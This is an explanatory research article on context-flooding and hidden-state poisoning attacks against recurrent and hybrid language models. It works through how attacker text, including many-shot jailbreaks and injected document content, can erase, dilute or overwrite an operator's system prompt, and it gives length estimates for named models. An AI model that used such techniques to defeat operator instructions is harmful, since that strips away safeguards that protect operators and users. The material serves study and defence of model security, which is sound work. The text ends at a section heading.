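# Context-flooding attacks on language models with compressed recurrent memory

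## What recurrent memory is and what a flood of text could do to it

Context flooding is an attack in which someone fills a language model's input with a large volume of text so that earlier instructions lose their effect. The target is usually the system prompt, the text that an operator (the company or person deploying the model) puts at the start of the input to govern everything after it. For example, a bank's system prompt might tell a chatbot to discuss only the bank's own products. An attacker might add a few hundred thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) after that rule, hoping that it will no longer affect the model's answer.

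Whether context flooding works could depend on how the model stores what it has read. Most language models are Transformers, whose attention layers keep a record of every token. A growing number of models replace most or all of these layers with recurrent ones, which compress everything so far into a memory of fixed size. Whether a fixed-size memory is easier to flood, as it seems to be, depends partly on what each kind of layer does when a new token arrives.

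### How the two kinds of layer store earlier text

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from each token: a key, which later queries are compared with; a value, which holds the information the token contributes when a query matches its key; and a query, which represents the information to look for in earlier text. The layer adds the key and value to its key-value cache and leaves the older entries unchanged. It then compares the current query with every key in the cache, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and outputs the weighted average of the values. The word "only" in the bank's rule still has its own entry after a million tokens, and a query that matches its key can retrieve it.

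A recurrent layer has no such list. It carries a recurrent state, h, and changes it at every token:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the layer's representation of token t, and h_(t-1) is the state after the previous token. A_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. In the simplest case it is a single number between 0 and 1, called the retention factor. B_t sets how the layer writes the new token into the state, and C_t sets how it reads the output y_t from the updated state. After the update, the layer cannot reread h_(t-1) or any earlier token.

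Kimi K3, a large open model from July 2026, has recurrent layers that each run many heads side by side. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the newsletter codepointer, each of these heads keeps a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers and uses the same amount of computation per token at token ten as at token one million. An ordinary attention head with keys and values of length 128 would add 256 numbers to its memory for every token. That memory would match the size of the matrix at 64 tokens and be more than 15,000 times as large at a million.

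In *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models*, Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024) rewrote attention, state-space models and older recurrent networks as one recurrence of the form above. They found that this recurrence can reproduce softmax attention exactly only if its state is infinitely large. The exponential inside the softmax expands into an infinite series of products of the query's and the key's entries, and the state would need room for every term. Linear attention removes the softmax, so a finite matrix is enough.

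The same algebra gives the exact condition that a system prompt has to survive. What token j still contributes to the output at a later token t is

C_t A_t A_(t-1) … A_(j+1) B_j x_j

so every token after j puts one more factor into the product. How fast the product shrinks differs a good deal between models. In early state-space models the A's were constants, and later text could wear an instruction down only by its length. Mamba made them depend on the token, and this gave whoever writes the later text some influence over how much of the earlier text the model keeps.

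That influence acts through the selection gate, usually written Δ_t. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) describes the gate's two extremes. The retention factor is exp(Δ_t A), where A is a learned negative number, and the write strength is proportional to Δ_t. When Δ_t is near zero, retention is near 1 and almost nothing new enters, so the token leaves the state nearly unchanged. When Δ_t is large, retention falls towards zero and the current token replaces nearly all of the state.

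### The main families

Plain linear attention adds the product of each key and value to a matrix without decaying its earlier contents. Gated linear attention shrinks the matrix before each addition, using retention factors that depend on the token. Mamba has a separate retention factor for each entry of its state, while its successor, Mamba-2, uses one for a whole head. RWKV, an open family of recurrent networks, keeps decaying sums of past values.

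Delta-rule models are more selective about what they overwrite. As *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report of one such model, explains, the layer looks up the value that its matrix S already returns for the new token's key, compares it with the new value, and writes only the difference:

S_t = S_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t-1) k_t) k_tᵀ

Here k_t and v_t are the key and the value, and β_t is a writing strength between 0 and 1. If β_t is 1 and the key has length 1, a lookup under k_t returns exactly v_t, so the new value has replaced the old one. Lookups under keys orthogonal to k_t are unchanged, so irrelevant text should do less harm to such a memory than the same amount of text whose keys resemble those of the system prompt, at least until the matrix runs out of independent directions. Later versions add forgetting. Gated DeltaNet has one retention factor per head, and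 Kimi Delta Attention has many, so parts of a head's matrix can fade at different rates. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses separate strengths for erasing and writing.

Hybrid models mix recurrent layers of any of these kinds with some ordinary attention layers.

### Models in use in late 2026

The large recurrent models that people use are hybrids. On its product page, *Kimi* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot describes K3 as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, available through its apps, coding tool and API. The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October, and Moonshot released its weights on November 4. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), an engineering post written with help from members of Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that every Qwen generation from 3.5 to 3.8 combines Gated DeltaNet with attention. The post also describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next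 as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B on December 4. This model presumably has a similar layout, since TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that it uses the latest Qwen architecture. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a Mamba hybrid with 550 billion parameters and a context window of a million tokens.

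In *hybrid attention*, Sebastian Raschka considers the ratio of recurrent to attention layers more informative than the word "hybrid". The table gives that ratio. The layer counts for the Kimi models come from Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, and those for Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller model in the same family as Ultra, come from Lockwood's *nemotron 3*.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Earlier tokens that an attention layer reads | Source |
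|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 | all | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 | up to 2,048 | Raschka |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36 (Gated DeltaNet) | 12 | up to 2,051 | LMSYS |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 (Mamba-2) | 8 | all | Lockwood |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 3 in every 4 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 1 in every 4 | all | *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* |

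Unlike textbook attention layers, those of K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next don't read the whole input at each step (fourth column). A small learned indexer scores the earlier text for each query, and the layer attends only to the best-scoring positions. (The Qwen model scores blocks of four tokens and keeps the top 512.) Nothing is lost, because every token stays available for selection at the next step. But the layer reads the system prompt only if the indexer selects it as part of the roughly two thousand positions, and in a flooded input the attacker wrote most of the candidates. A good indexer might pick the instruction every time, but we can't tell from the design alone whether it will.

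Models without attention layers are much smaller, for example Mistral's Codestral-Mamba with 7.3 billion parameters. They are useful here mostly for testing, because a failure in a pure recurrent model is easier to trace to its memory.

### Who writes what, and in which order

The operator writes a rule first, without knowing what will follow. The attacker then adds a long text, and the question comes last. A recurrent layer can access the rule only through its state, which every one of the attacker's tokens has updated by the time the question arrives.

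The attacker may be the user, who then also writes the question, or someone who has planted text in a web page or document that an innocent user asks about, which is prompt injection. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) discuss the second case, pointing to tools that summarize scientific papers, since some people already hide instructions in papers. Their test prompts follow the order above: abstracts that contain the relevant facts, a short attacking phrase, other abstracts as a distraction, and finally true-or-false questions about the first abstracts. They consider an attacker who can only type text, like any chatbot user, and a stronger one who can inspect the model's internals. The stronger attacker is realistic for Kimi K3 or Nemotron because anybody can download the weights. The prompts test whether the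 model retains facts, not whether it still follows a rule.

Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and Kimi advises anyone who needs firm boundaries to state them in the system prompt or in a project's instruction file. After a K3 agent has worked through several hundred thousand tokens of code and web pages, those boundaries are far back in the input, and 69 of the model's 93 layers can access them only through a compressed state.

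### Three ways for an instruction to fail

A flooded model may break its operator's rule because the instruction has been lost from memory. The model then cannot repeat the rule when asked and acts as if nobody had given it. Yarden and colleagues found that limited capacity does not fully explain this kind of forgetting. They gave two Mamba-2 models a name, then a long phonebook, and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models could in principle have ignored every other entry, much as a system prompt indicates from the start what a model should retain. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Marking the right entry with a single word more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks, so its state did have room for the number.

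The problem was in the gates. A layer computes its gate from the current token's representation. Information that the token mattered for the earlier request took nearly ten layers to build up in that representation, and several more to affect the gates. By then, many of the layers that should have stored the number had already failed to do so. When the researchers copied the gate values of about ten tokens from the marked version of a prompt into the unmarked one, almost the whole deficit disappeared. The test used harmless phonebooks and involved no attacker, but it gives some reason to doubt that stating in a system prompt that it is important can protect it, because the early layers may process the text before that statement can affect their gates.

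A model may also remember the instruction without obeying it. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on two small hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. After each model read an instruction, such as to answer only in French, the researchers kept either the key-value cache or the recurrent state, reset the other, and asked a question in a different language. With only the cache, the models could name French as the required language but replied in English; they used the right language about 1% of the time. With only the state, they kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy at following the language rule, but could no longer look up a single item from a list.

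A model with half its memory missing may be in a condition it never met in training, so the researchers also combined the cache from one complete context with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer took its facts from the cache and its language from the state. In other words, the cache held the instruction and the state put it into effect. The models were small, the prompts short and the rules innocuous, so it's unclear how far this applies to a safety rule in a model the size of K3. Still, a hybrid's ability to recite its system prompt word for word doesn't show that it still follows it. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) suggests that the split may arise because the linear-attention layers in hybrids build the query that the attention layers then use for lookup. If so, damage to the recurrent part could send the wrong query to an intact cache.

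Finally, the model may break down altogether and stop answering anything sensibly. Test scores can hide this. On the scale Le Mercier and colleagues use, 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect, so a model that has lost the facts gets the same 0 as a model that has stopped working. Their most destructive phrase, which an automated search found and which contained a reserved control token, took the hybrid Jamba-1.7-Mini from nearly 1 to 0. It also took Pythia-2.8B, a pure Transformer with no recurrent state to overwrite, to 0. Pythia's result is only weak evidence of a general breakdown, because Pythia had never scored above 0.06 on clean prompts and three better-trained Transformers withstood the same phrase. Asking an easy, unrelated question after the attack would distinguish lost facts from a general breakdown far better than the score does.

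### Instructions in the prompt and refusals in the weights

A system prompt exists only in the cache and the state, and both start empty with each new input. A developer trains refusals into a model's weights, the fixed numbers that the layers use to compute their keys, queries, gates and everything else. No input changes the weights. An attacker who completely wiped a recurrent model's state would therefore return the model to its default behavior, including its refusals. Something like this happened in the French experiment, where the models without their recurrent state reverted to English.

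Erasing the system prompt from memory can remove rules that appear only there, such as which topics a chatbot must avoid, which tools an agent may not use without approval, and which data it has to keep confidential. It can also make a model more cautious than the operator wanted, for example when a medical service uses its system prompt to permit frank answers about drug doses.

Long inputs can still overcome trained refusals. The weights determine how the model responds to a given state, but the attacker's text shapes much of that state. A many-shot jailbreak is a long run of invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. With enough examples, it can outweigh the trained tendency to refuse without erasing anything.

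### Why a weak memory might also help the defender

A recurrent state has a fixed size, so text added by an attacker could overwrite earlier instructions stored in it. Long inputs also dilute an old instruction in attention, because the weights must sum to one and more tokens share them. But the instruction's entry stays intact, and a query that matches it well enough can still retrieve it.

However, the state compresses the attacker's text in the same way as the operator's. The later parts of a long attack therefore degrade the model's memory of the earlier parts, just as they degrade its memory of the system prompt. This forgetting is enough to erase a rule, but it may weaken a many-shot jailbreak, which requires the model to retain the attacker's examples and learn from them. A model that has kept only traces of the first few hundred dialogues may respond as if it had read a much shorter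 attack.

How reassuring this is depends on what a state keeps when it cannot keep everything. Afendulev and colleagues gave their hybrids a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then asked whether "sleep", which was not on the list, had been there. With only the recurrent state, the models tended to say yes. The state had kept the gist of the list but lost the items, and it was also the part of the model that carried language and persona. A thousand dialogues in which an assistant cheerfully complies have a very consistent gist, which may be all that a recurrent model retains of them.

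## How fast earlier instructions fade as text accumulates

An instruction fades from a recurrent state by repeated multiplication. If h_s is the state just after the last token of the system prompt, applying the update n more times gives the unrolled recurrence:

h_(s+n) = A_(s+n) … A_(s+2) A_(s+1) h_s + W

The first term is what remains of everything the layer had stored by the end of the system prompt, and W collects what the n later tokens wrote. (Later tokens can also carry traces of the prompt that they picked up in lower layers, so in a deep model some of it comes back in through W.)

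In Mamba, the product simplifies because multiplying the factors exp(Δ_t A) adds their exponents. A channel (one entry of the state, with its own value of A) therefore keeps a fraction exp(A × ΣΔ) of its old content, where ΣΔ is the sum of the later gates. If A is −1 and the later gates add up to 4.6, the channel keeps 1% of its old content. That sum can come from a single token or from 4,600 tokens with gates of 0.001 each.

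The operator can't influence those gates. Their values also don't depend on what the state holds, as Yarden and colleagues point out, so a token that removes half of some small talk from a channel also removes half of any safety rule stored there. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced the architecture, presents resetting as a useful feature, for example where an unrelated document begins. The damage depends on the gate values as well as the length of the text, so a hundred thousand tokens with gates near zero would barely affect the system prompt.

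### A worked example with 10,000 tokens

Suppose the retention factor is the same at every token, and a user adds 10,000 tokens after the system prompt. With a factor of 0.999, the prompt's contribution halves every 693 tokens, so 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, of it remains. With a factor of 0.9999, it halves every 6,931 tokens, and about 37% remains.

An attention layer that weighted all tokens equally would put 200/10,200, or about 2%, of its weight on the prompt. This can't be compared directly with the 37%, which is how much of the prompt's original contribution remains in the recurrent state. The state also holds 10,000 newer writes. If all writes start out equally large, the prompt's share of the total with a decay factor of 0.9999 is only 1.1%.

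| Memory | Prompt's contribution left after 10,000 tokens | Prompt's share of the total after 10,000 tokens | Share after 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, factor 0.999 | 0.005% | 0.0008% | practically zero |
| Recurrent, factor 0.9999 | 37% | 1.1% | 0.00009% |
| Recurrent, no decay | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Uniform attention | 100% (entries unchanged) | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The third row describes plain linear attention, which has no explicit way to suppress stale content, as *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) notes. The prompt's share falls exactly as it does under uniform attention. With any constant decay, the share eventually falls exponentially, and for a factor of 0.9999, most of the drop occurs between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. A system prompt could therefore work well in short tests but lose its influence in a long agent session.

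These shares account only for the size of each write. In a real state, writes also point in different directions, which affects whether a later layer can pick out the old ones.

### Dilution in attention

Real attention is also uneven, because a query can give more weight to keys that match it. The score advantage a matching key needs grows slowly with the length of the input. To receive half the weight among a million other entries with equal scores, an entry needs a score about 13.8 higher than theirs, which is the natural logarithm of a million. An advantage of 10 would give it only 2% of the weight, and an advantage of 17 would give it 96%. But an attacker can also write keys that match the query.

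*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how fast a prompt's influence fades in small Transformers, using Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal representations at the same points in that text. Because the later text was identical, any difference came from the prompts.

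The difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of later tokens. Uniform attention alone would give α = 1. Beyond the first layers, trained models had exponents of about 0.55–0.7 and untrained ones about 0.2–0.5. At the trained rates, about 20–28% of the difference remains after a tenfold increase in later text. In a recurrent channel with a decay factor of 0.999 per token, the remaining contribution falls from 37% after 1,000 tokens to 0.005% after 10,000.

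Training speeds up forgetting. Xiang traces this to what the paper calls relay, in which information passes from the prompt to a later token and from that token to a still later one, so traces of the prompt survive even when no token reads it directly. In untrained networks, relay carries most of what remains of the prompt after a long text, but training suppresses it early on.

In other measurements, two unrelated prompts faded about as fast as two that differed in a single word, so making an instruction more distinctive would raise the starting point without slowing the decline. In the deeper layers of trained models, coherent text generally made the prompt fade faster than sentences in random order did. Xiang suggests, but did not test, that coherent text gives those layers more relevant recent material to attend to. If so, a coherent document would work better for an attacker than a jumbled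 one, although the effect on the exponent was modest (less than 0.2).

Xiang also proved that the difference is at most a constant times P (log t)^(L−1) / t, for a prompt of P tokens and a model with L layers. The proof starts from the prompt's share of attention, which can't exceed P e^g / (P + t), where g is the gap between a query's highest and lowest scores. Relay then adds the logarithms. The result is asymptotic in t and constrains very little at practical lengths. In the trained Pythia-160m, the median gap was 17–18 in the first three layers and larger in deeper ones. Even a gap of 17 makes e^g more than ten million, so for a 200-token prompt, the bound on attention share would drop below 100% only after billions of tokens.

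A query also needs a large gap to find one rule in a flood of text. But some of the measured gap doesn't help with this, because it comes from attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention weight but carry little information.

Transformers can stop following their system prompts even without an attacker. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and made it write 2,048 tokens. Only 31% of the samples were in French throughout. Raising the attention scores of the prompt's tokens increased this to 94%, but the model also wrote more about the instruction itself. Some of the late text was filler, since the model had to keep writing after its story had ended. In tests on a larger Qwen model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the length of the text. The same fix can't be applied to a recurrent layer, which has no separate entries for the prompt's tokens.

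When the models wrote freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the generated text after 512 tokens, with 81–84% accuracy against 50% for guessing. It could no longer recover the prompt's details. The internal trace of the language had also faded, but each sentence in French, for example, made the next one more likely to be French. In an ordinary conversation, a model's replies that follow a rule might preserve that rule in the same way. A flood contains no such replies unless the attacker includes them.

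### Recency in recurrent models

For recurrent layers, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that influence declines exponentially. They define the influence of token s on the output at token t as the derivative of the output with respect to that token, so roughly how much a small change in the one would change the other. If every retention factor lies strictly between 0 and 1, this influence is at most

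C exp(−κ (t − s)), with κ = log(1/A_max)

where A_max is the largest retention factor in any channel at any token, and C doesn't depend on the distance. The proof follows from the unrolled recurrence. Token s affects later outputs through what it writes and through how its gate scales the existing state, and both effects then pass through all the later factors, none of which exceeds A_max.

The theorem covers Mamba and many forms of linear attention with decay, including those whose gates depend on the token. The bound falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on A_max. If A_max is 0.9999, the bound falls by a factor of 2.7 every 10,000 tokens, which might not matter for a chatbot with short conversations. Because A_max depends on the weights, training could in principle slow the decay enough that it matters only at lengths nobody uses. Wang and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning a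 model to respect its system prompt may not cure the weakness, because the recency bias is there whatever the weights, therefore seems too strong.

In trained Mamba models of several sizes, a token's influence decayed almost exponentially with distance. In Pythia, a Transformer, the tokens at the beginning and end of the input had the most influence. A system prompt comes at the beginning, which is a favorable position in Pythia but a poor one in Mamba.

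Retrieval showed the same contrast. Wang and colleagues inserted a false statement into long documents, for example that Madrid is the capital of France, and then asked the models about it. Mistral-7B, a Transformer, did about equally well wherever the statement was. Codestral-Mamba did better when the statement was near the end than when it was near the beginning.

They also tested the effect of corrupting part of the input. They trained small three-layer models to classify images, feeding in each image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, and then replaced some of the pixels with random noise. The table gives the accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 10. H3 is an earlier state-space model.

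| Model | No noise | Noise in first 32 | Noise in last 32 | Noise in first 96 | Noise in last 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 12.6 | 64.7 | 9.8 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 46.6 | 15.0 | 46.0 | 13.8 |
| H3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 56.9 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 53.5 | 37.0 | 43.1 |

Mamba depended far more on the last pixels of the image than on the first. Noise in the last ten pixels, under 1% of the image, cut its accuracy to 34.8%, while noise in the first 256, a quarter of the image, left it at 59.7%. For small corruptions, the Transformer depended more on the early pixels.

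Wang and colleagues infer that state-space language models are particularly vulnerable to jailbreak instructions at the end of the input, but their experiments attacked only image models. The random noise they used was unlike the models' training data and may have produced extreme gate values, so ordinary recency may not explain the whole drop. Nothing about the image task required the models to treat the first row of pixels as special, whereas a developer can train a language model to prioritize what comes first.

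Some evidence suggests that Mamba language models are less one-sided than this. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) describes better recall for early as well as late items in a sequence. Inserting random tokens between the sequence and the question hurt recall most for the latest items. A single constant retention factor can't produce that, since the extra tokens would shrink every earlier item by the same fraction. A mixture of fast and slow channels could, if the fast channels held the recent items and lost them first, while the early items depended on channels that barely decay. How long a system prompt survives would then depend on the slowest channels that the model still reads, and an average decay rate would be misleading.

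### When new text outweighs the old state

Knowing how fast the old state shrinks doesn't yet give the point at which the attacker's text takes over. Le Mercier and colleagues derive a sufficient length from the unrolled recurrence. Consider a set of tokens for which no retention factor in any channel exceeds some number ρ below 1. After L tokens from this set, what remains of the old state has a size of at most ρ^L ‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is its size at the start. Now let m be the size of the largest write that any token in the set can make, and let the attacker put that token last, so that no later factor shrinks its write. This one write is larger than everything left of the old state once ρ^L ‖h‖ < m. Taking logarithms gives

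L > log(‖h‖/m) / (−log ρ)

Suppose the old state is 1,000 times as large as the largest write. The attacker then needs 6 tokens if ρ = 0.3, about 690 if ρ = 0.99, and about 69,000 if ρ = 0.9999. The same inequality therefore covers both a short phrase of strongly erasing tokens and a flood of ordinary text. A larger old state helps the defender very little, because even one a million times the size of the largest write would only double each of these lengths.

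Le Mercier and colleagues built up phrases of six tokens and saw a roughly exponential takeover in Mamba's first layer, as the bound predicts.

The condition on ρ is demanding because it applies to every channel. If one channel has a factor of 0.9999 and all the others have 0.3, the bound is 69,000 tokens, although six would replace nearly everything outside that one channel. If a single channel has a factor of exactly 1, −log ρ is zero and no length is enough. The bound is a length that guarantees the attacker success, but a shorter text may well work too, so a defender can't use it as a safe limit. Mamba-2 has a single factor per head, so one token can clear a whole head at once, but meeting the bound requires low factors in all heads at the same time. Le Mercier and colleagues expect this to make effective phrases harder to find.

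The inequality also compares the old state with only one of the attacker's writes, and the others could partly cancel that one, so the inequality doesn't quite match the idea of taking over.

A layer may still be able to read old content that newer text outweighs. For example, suppose a state has two entries, and the system prompt has left 0.001 in the first while the attacker's text has put 1 in the second. A read-out C_t that uses only the first entry recovers the old content perfectly, and later layers can scale it back up. If both values are in the same entry, however, the layer can read only their sum. If the computer stores numbers to about three significant digits, 1.001 is rounded to 1 and the system prompt's contribution is lost.

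Comparing sizes can't settle which of these cases applies in a trained model, but trying to read the state is a more direct approach. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trains a decoder to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states of a frozen Mamba model. The reconstructions lost significantly more tokens from mathematical text, sometimes in sequences of only 16 tokens or so. What a state loses evidently depends on the kind of content as well as on the distance. The same method could measure how much of a system prompt survives a flood, though a successful reconstruction would only show that the information is in the state, and the model might still not use it.

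### Channels that never forget

If slow channels keep old instructions alive, a designer might want to set every retention factor close to 1. Wang and colleagues have a second theorem that suggests why this is a bad idea. It requires that each retention factor and its write strength add up to at most 1, and that the written values include both positive and negative ones. Then the largest difference between the states at any two points of a sequence of T tokens is at most

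(1 − A_min^(T−1)) × the largest difference between the inputs written

where A_min is the smallest retention factor. With A_min = 0.9999 and 10,000 tokens, the states can differ by at most 63% as much as the inputs. A channel that forgets almost nothing works like a running average, so the rule is still in there, but blended with everything else. Wang and colleagues call this over-smoothing.

The guarantee weakens as inputs get longer. With A_min = 0.999 and the same 10,000 tokens, the bracket is above 0.9999, so the theorem by itself doesn't show that long inputs must blur the state. The measurements are more convincing. In a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters, the representations of different tokens became more alike from layer to layer, faster than in a Transformer of the same size. This also limits the benefit of adding layers. Extra layers helped Mamba models use longer contexts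 up to a point, but among models trained on 2,048 tokens, those with more than 48 layers did worse than those with 16.

Polarization, a proposed remedy, fixes one channel's retention factor at 1 and another's at 0, and leaves the rest to training. The first channel keeps a sum of everything, and the second holds only the current token, which counteracts the blending. Small Mamba models were tested on recalling which value went with which key. With 256 pairs, fixing one channel at 1 raised a two-layer model's accuracy from 36% to 56%. Fixing both channels raised a four-layer model's accuracy from 34% to 82%.

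No token can clear the channel at 1, because setting A to zero makes exp(Δ_t A) equal 1 whatever the gate does. The recency theorem no longer applies, and the dominance bound can't hold for a state that includes such a channel. But the channel also keeps everything the attacker writes, so a flood could still dilute the prompt. In the first table's row without decay, 100,000 tokens reduce the prompt's share to 0.2%, which is far more than exponential decay would leave. It's unclear whether a model could find its instructions in the accumulated sum, and recalling pairs from a harmless list isn't a close test of that.

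### Overwriting by address in delta-rule models

Delta-rule models don't fade in the same way, and flooding them takes something other than sheer volume. *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) writes their update in a form that separates what the layer erases from what it adds:

S_t = S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The bracket replaces the retention factor. When k_t has length 1, the bracket multiplies whatever the matrix stores in the direction of k_t by 1 − β_t and leaves everything at right angles to k_t unchanged. The largest retention in any single head with more than one key dimension is therefore 1, so the dominance bound never applies to such a head.

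This doesn't make the memory safe. In a head with 128 key dimensions, the size used in Kimi K3, 128 tokens with mutually perpendicular keys and β = 1 would erase everything. A million tokens that reused the same ten keys would affect at most ten directions, leaving intact whatever the system prompt had stored in the other 118. Random keys fall in between. With β = 1, each removes on average 1/128 of the squared size of the old content, which leaves 1% after about 590 tokens. With β = 0.1, the same loss takes about 3,100 tokens. Real keys are neither random nor exact repeats, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why the variety of keys should matter more than the length of the text, at least when those keys don't resemble the system prompt's.

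That describes a pure DeltaNet, which has no forgetting, according to *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026). The large models in use add forgetting. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) says that the single retention factor in Gated DeltaNet helps with cluttered contexts and gives a direct way to clear the memory, but loses some of the original rule's selectivity. An attacker whose text can lower that factor no longer needs to match or cover the prompt's keys. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate factor for each key channel, so the attacker would have to lower the factors of all the channels that hold the instruction. In both designs, how much of the instruction remains again depends on the product of retention factors, so the arithmetic for 0.999 and 0.9999 applies again.

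*KDA+* (2026) observes that even in Kimi Delta Attention, a single gate controls both erasing and writing in the correction step. A token that erases an old association in this step therefore writes its own value in the same place. Flooding that works this way would tend to replace an instruction with the attacker's content, which may be worse for the operator than only losing the instruction.

Some newer designs loosen the connection between a token's key and what the token erases. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* lets a token erase at one address and write at another, and *The Query Knows What to Forget* adds a correction at right angles to the current key. These changes should help a model clear out material it no longer needs, but they also let a token remove content stored under keys quite unlike its own. That would help an attacker whose text doesn't resemble the system prompt.

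## What happens when the memory is too full

An instruction can survive in a recurrent state and still be hard to read, because the state mixes it with everything else. A head adds all its writes to one matrix. A lookup applies the query to the whole matrix, so any other content that responds to the query comes out too, an effect known as interference. For Mamba-2, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, split the output into the wanted item s and a retrieval error:

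y_t = a_s (C_t B_s) x_s + Σ_(i≠s) a_i (C_t B_i) x_i

Here B_i is the key of token i, x_i is its value, C_t is the query, and a_i is the fraction of token i's write that remains after later retention factors are applied. Fading shrinks a_s in the first term. The sum is the interference, to which every other item contributes in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query. If all the keys were perpendicular, the sum would be zero. But a head with 128 key dimensions can hold at most 128 perpendicular keys, and many system prompts alone have more than 128 tokens.

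### How stored items corrupt one another

*Integral DeltaNet* (2026) gives a minimal example with three keys, where the first is the sum of the other two. Lookup is linear, so the first key must return the sum of what the other two return. No update rule can therefore store three unrelated values under these keys.

With random keys, the error builds up gradually. If stored items don't fade and their values are equal in size, each unrelated item in a head with 128 key dimensions adds on average 1/128 of the signal's squared size to the squared error. About 128 such items therefore make the error as large as the signal. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) counts this gradual decline as an advantage over memories that evict whole entries.

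The error grows faster when the items resemble one another. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) estimates it as proportional to the number of facts times the similarity of their keys. Errors from unrelated items partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of items. If both the keys and the values are alike, the errors don't cancel, and 100 writes can cause as much error as 10,000 unrelated writes with overlaps of the same size. A thousand invented dialogues that all show the same behavior are probably closer to the case where errors don't cancel.

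*Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) measured the effect of similar keys. At a fixed state size, its model retrieved 30% of the values stored under single letters but only 3% of those stored under long random identifiers, which are harder to tell apart. Full attention retrieved 95% of the values stored under letters. Better training could reduce collisions, but the model also replaces outdated values through them. When a user corrects a date, the new value should overwrite the old one. An attacker's "correction" of a rule would use the same mechanism.

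### How many facts a state can hold

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, calculated how far interference limits recall. They analyzed a single simplified Mamba layer without gates or decay, which reads a list of key-value pairs and must return the value for a given key. It succeeds with a probability of about

p = Φ( √(N D / (a N_f + N)) − √(2 log V) )

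where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, N the state size per channel, D the width of the token representations, N_f the number of facts and V the size of the vocabulary. The constant a is 1 for a single question and about 5/4 for many. The first root compares the signal with the noise. The second is roughly how high the noise reaches for the most misleading of V possible answers.

The table applies the formula to a model with N = 75 and D = 150 that has to answer many questions.

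| Facts in the input | Recall, vocabulary of 1,000 | Recall, vocabulary of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 77% |
| 500 | 61% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 4% |

Koren and colleagues trained a model of this size over the same range. The results broadly followed the formula, although accuracy depended on the vocabulary somewhat more strongly than predicted. To hold twice as many facts equally well, a model needs about twice as much state. Koren and colleagues also proved that the number of bits in any fixed-size state must grow at least in proportion to N_f log V, so a better update rule can't avoid this requirement.

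In this simplified layer, the operator's facts have no priority over the attacker's. With 500 facts and the smaller vocabulary, each has a 61% chance of being retrievable. If a rule depends on five of them and the chances are independent, all five survive about 8% of the time. A detailed system prompt with named tools, limits and exceptions should therefore fail well before a simple one. (An instruction to answer in French isn't really a key-value pair, and may survive much longer as part of the state's gist.)

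The formula also depends on the number of facts, not the number of tokens, so a long repetitive text should do less harm than a shorter one full of distinct names and numbers. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in Mamba models with 130 million parameters. The models could retrieve a single pair from inputs of up to 60,000 tokens, but accuracy dropped sharply when a 4,000-token input contained many pairs, or a few widely scattered ones.

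In one test, which resembles a conflict between two instructions, several key-value pairs had the same key but different values. A model always trained with the facts at the start mostly returned the earliest values, while one trained with the facts at the end mostly returned the latest. A developer could perhaps train a recurrent model to favor whatever came first, though results from a tiny model on an artificial task are weak evidence for that.

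### Why trained models remember less than they could

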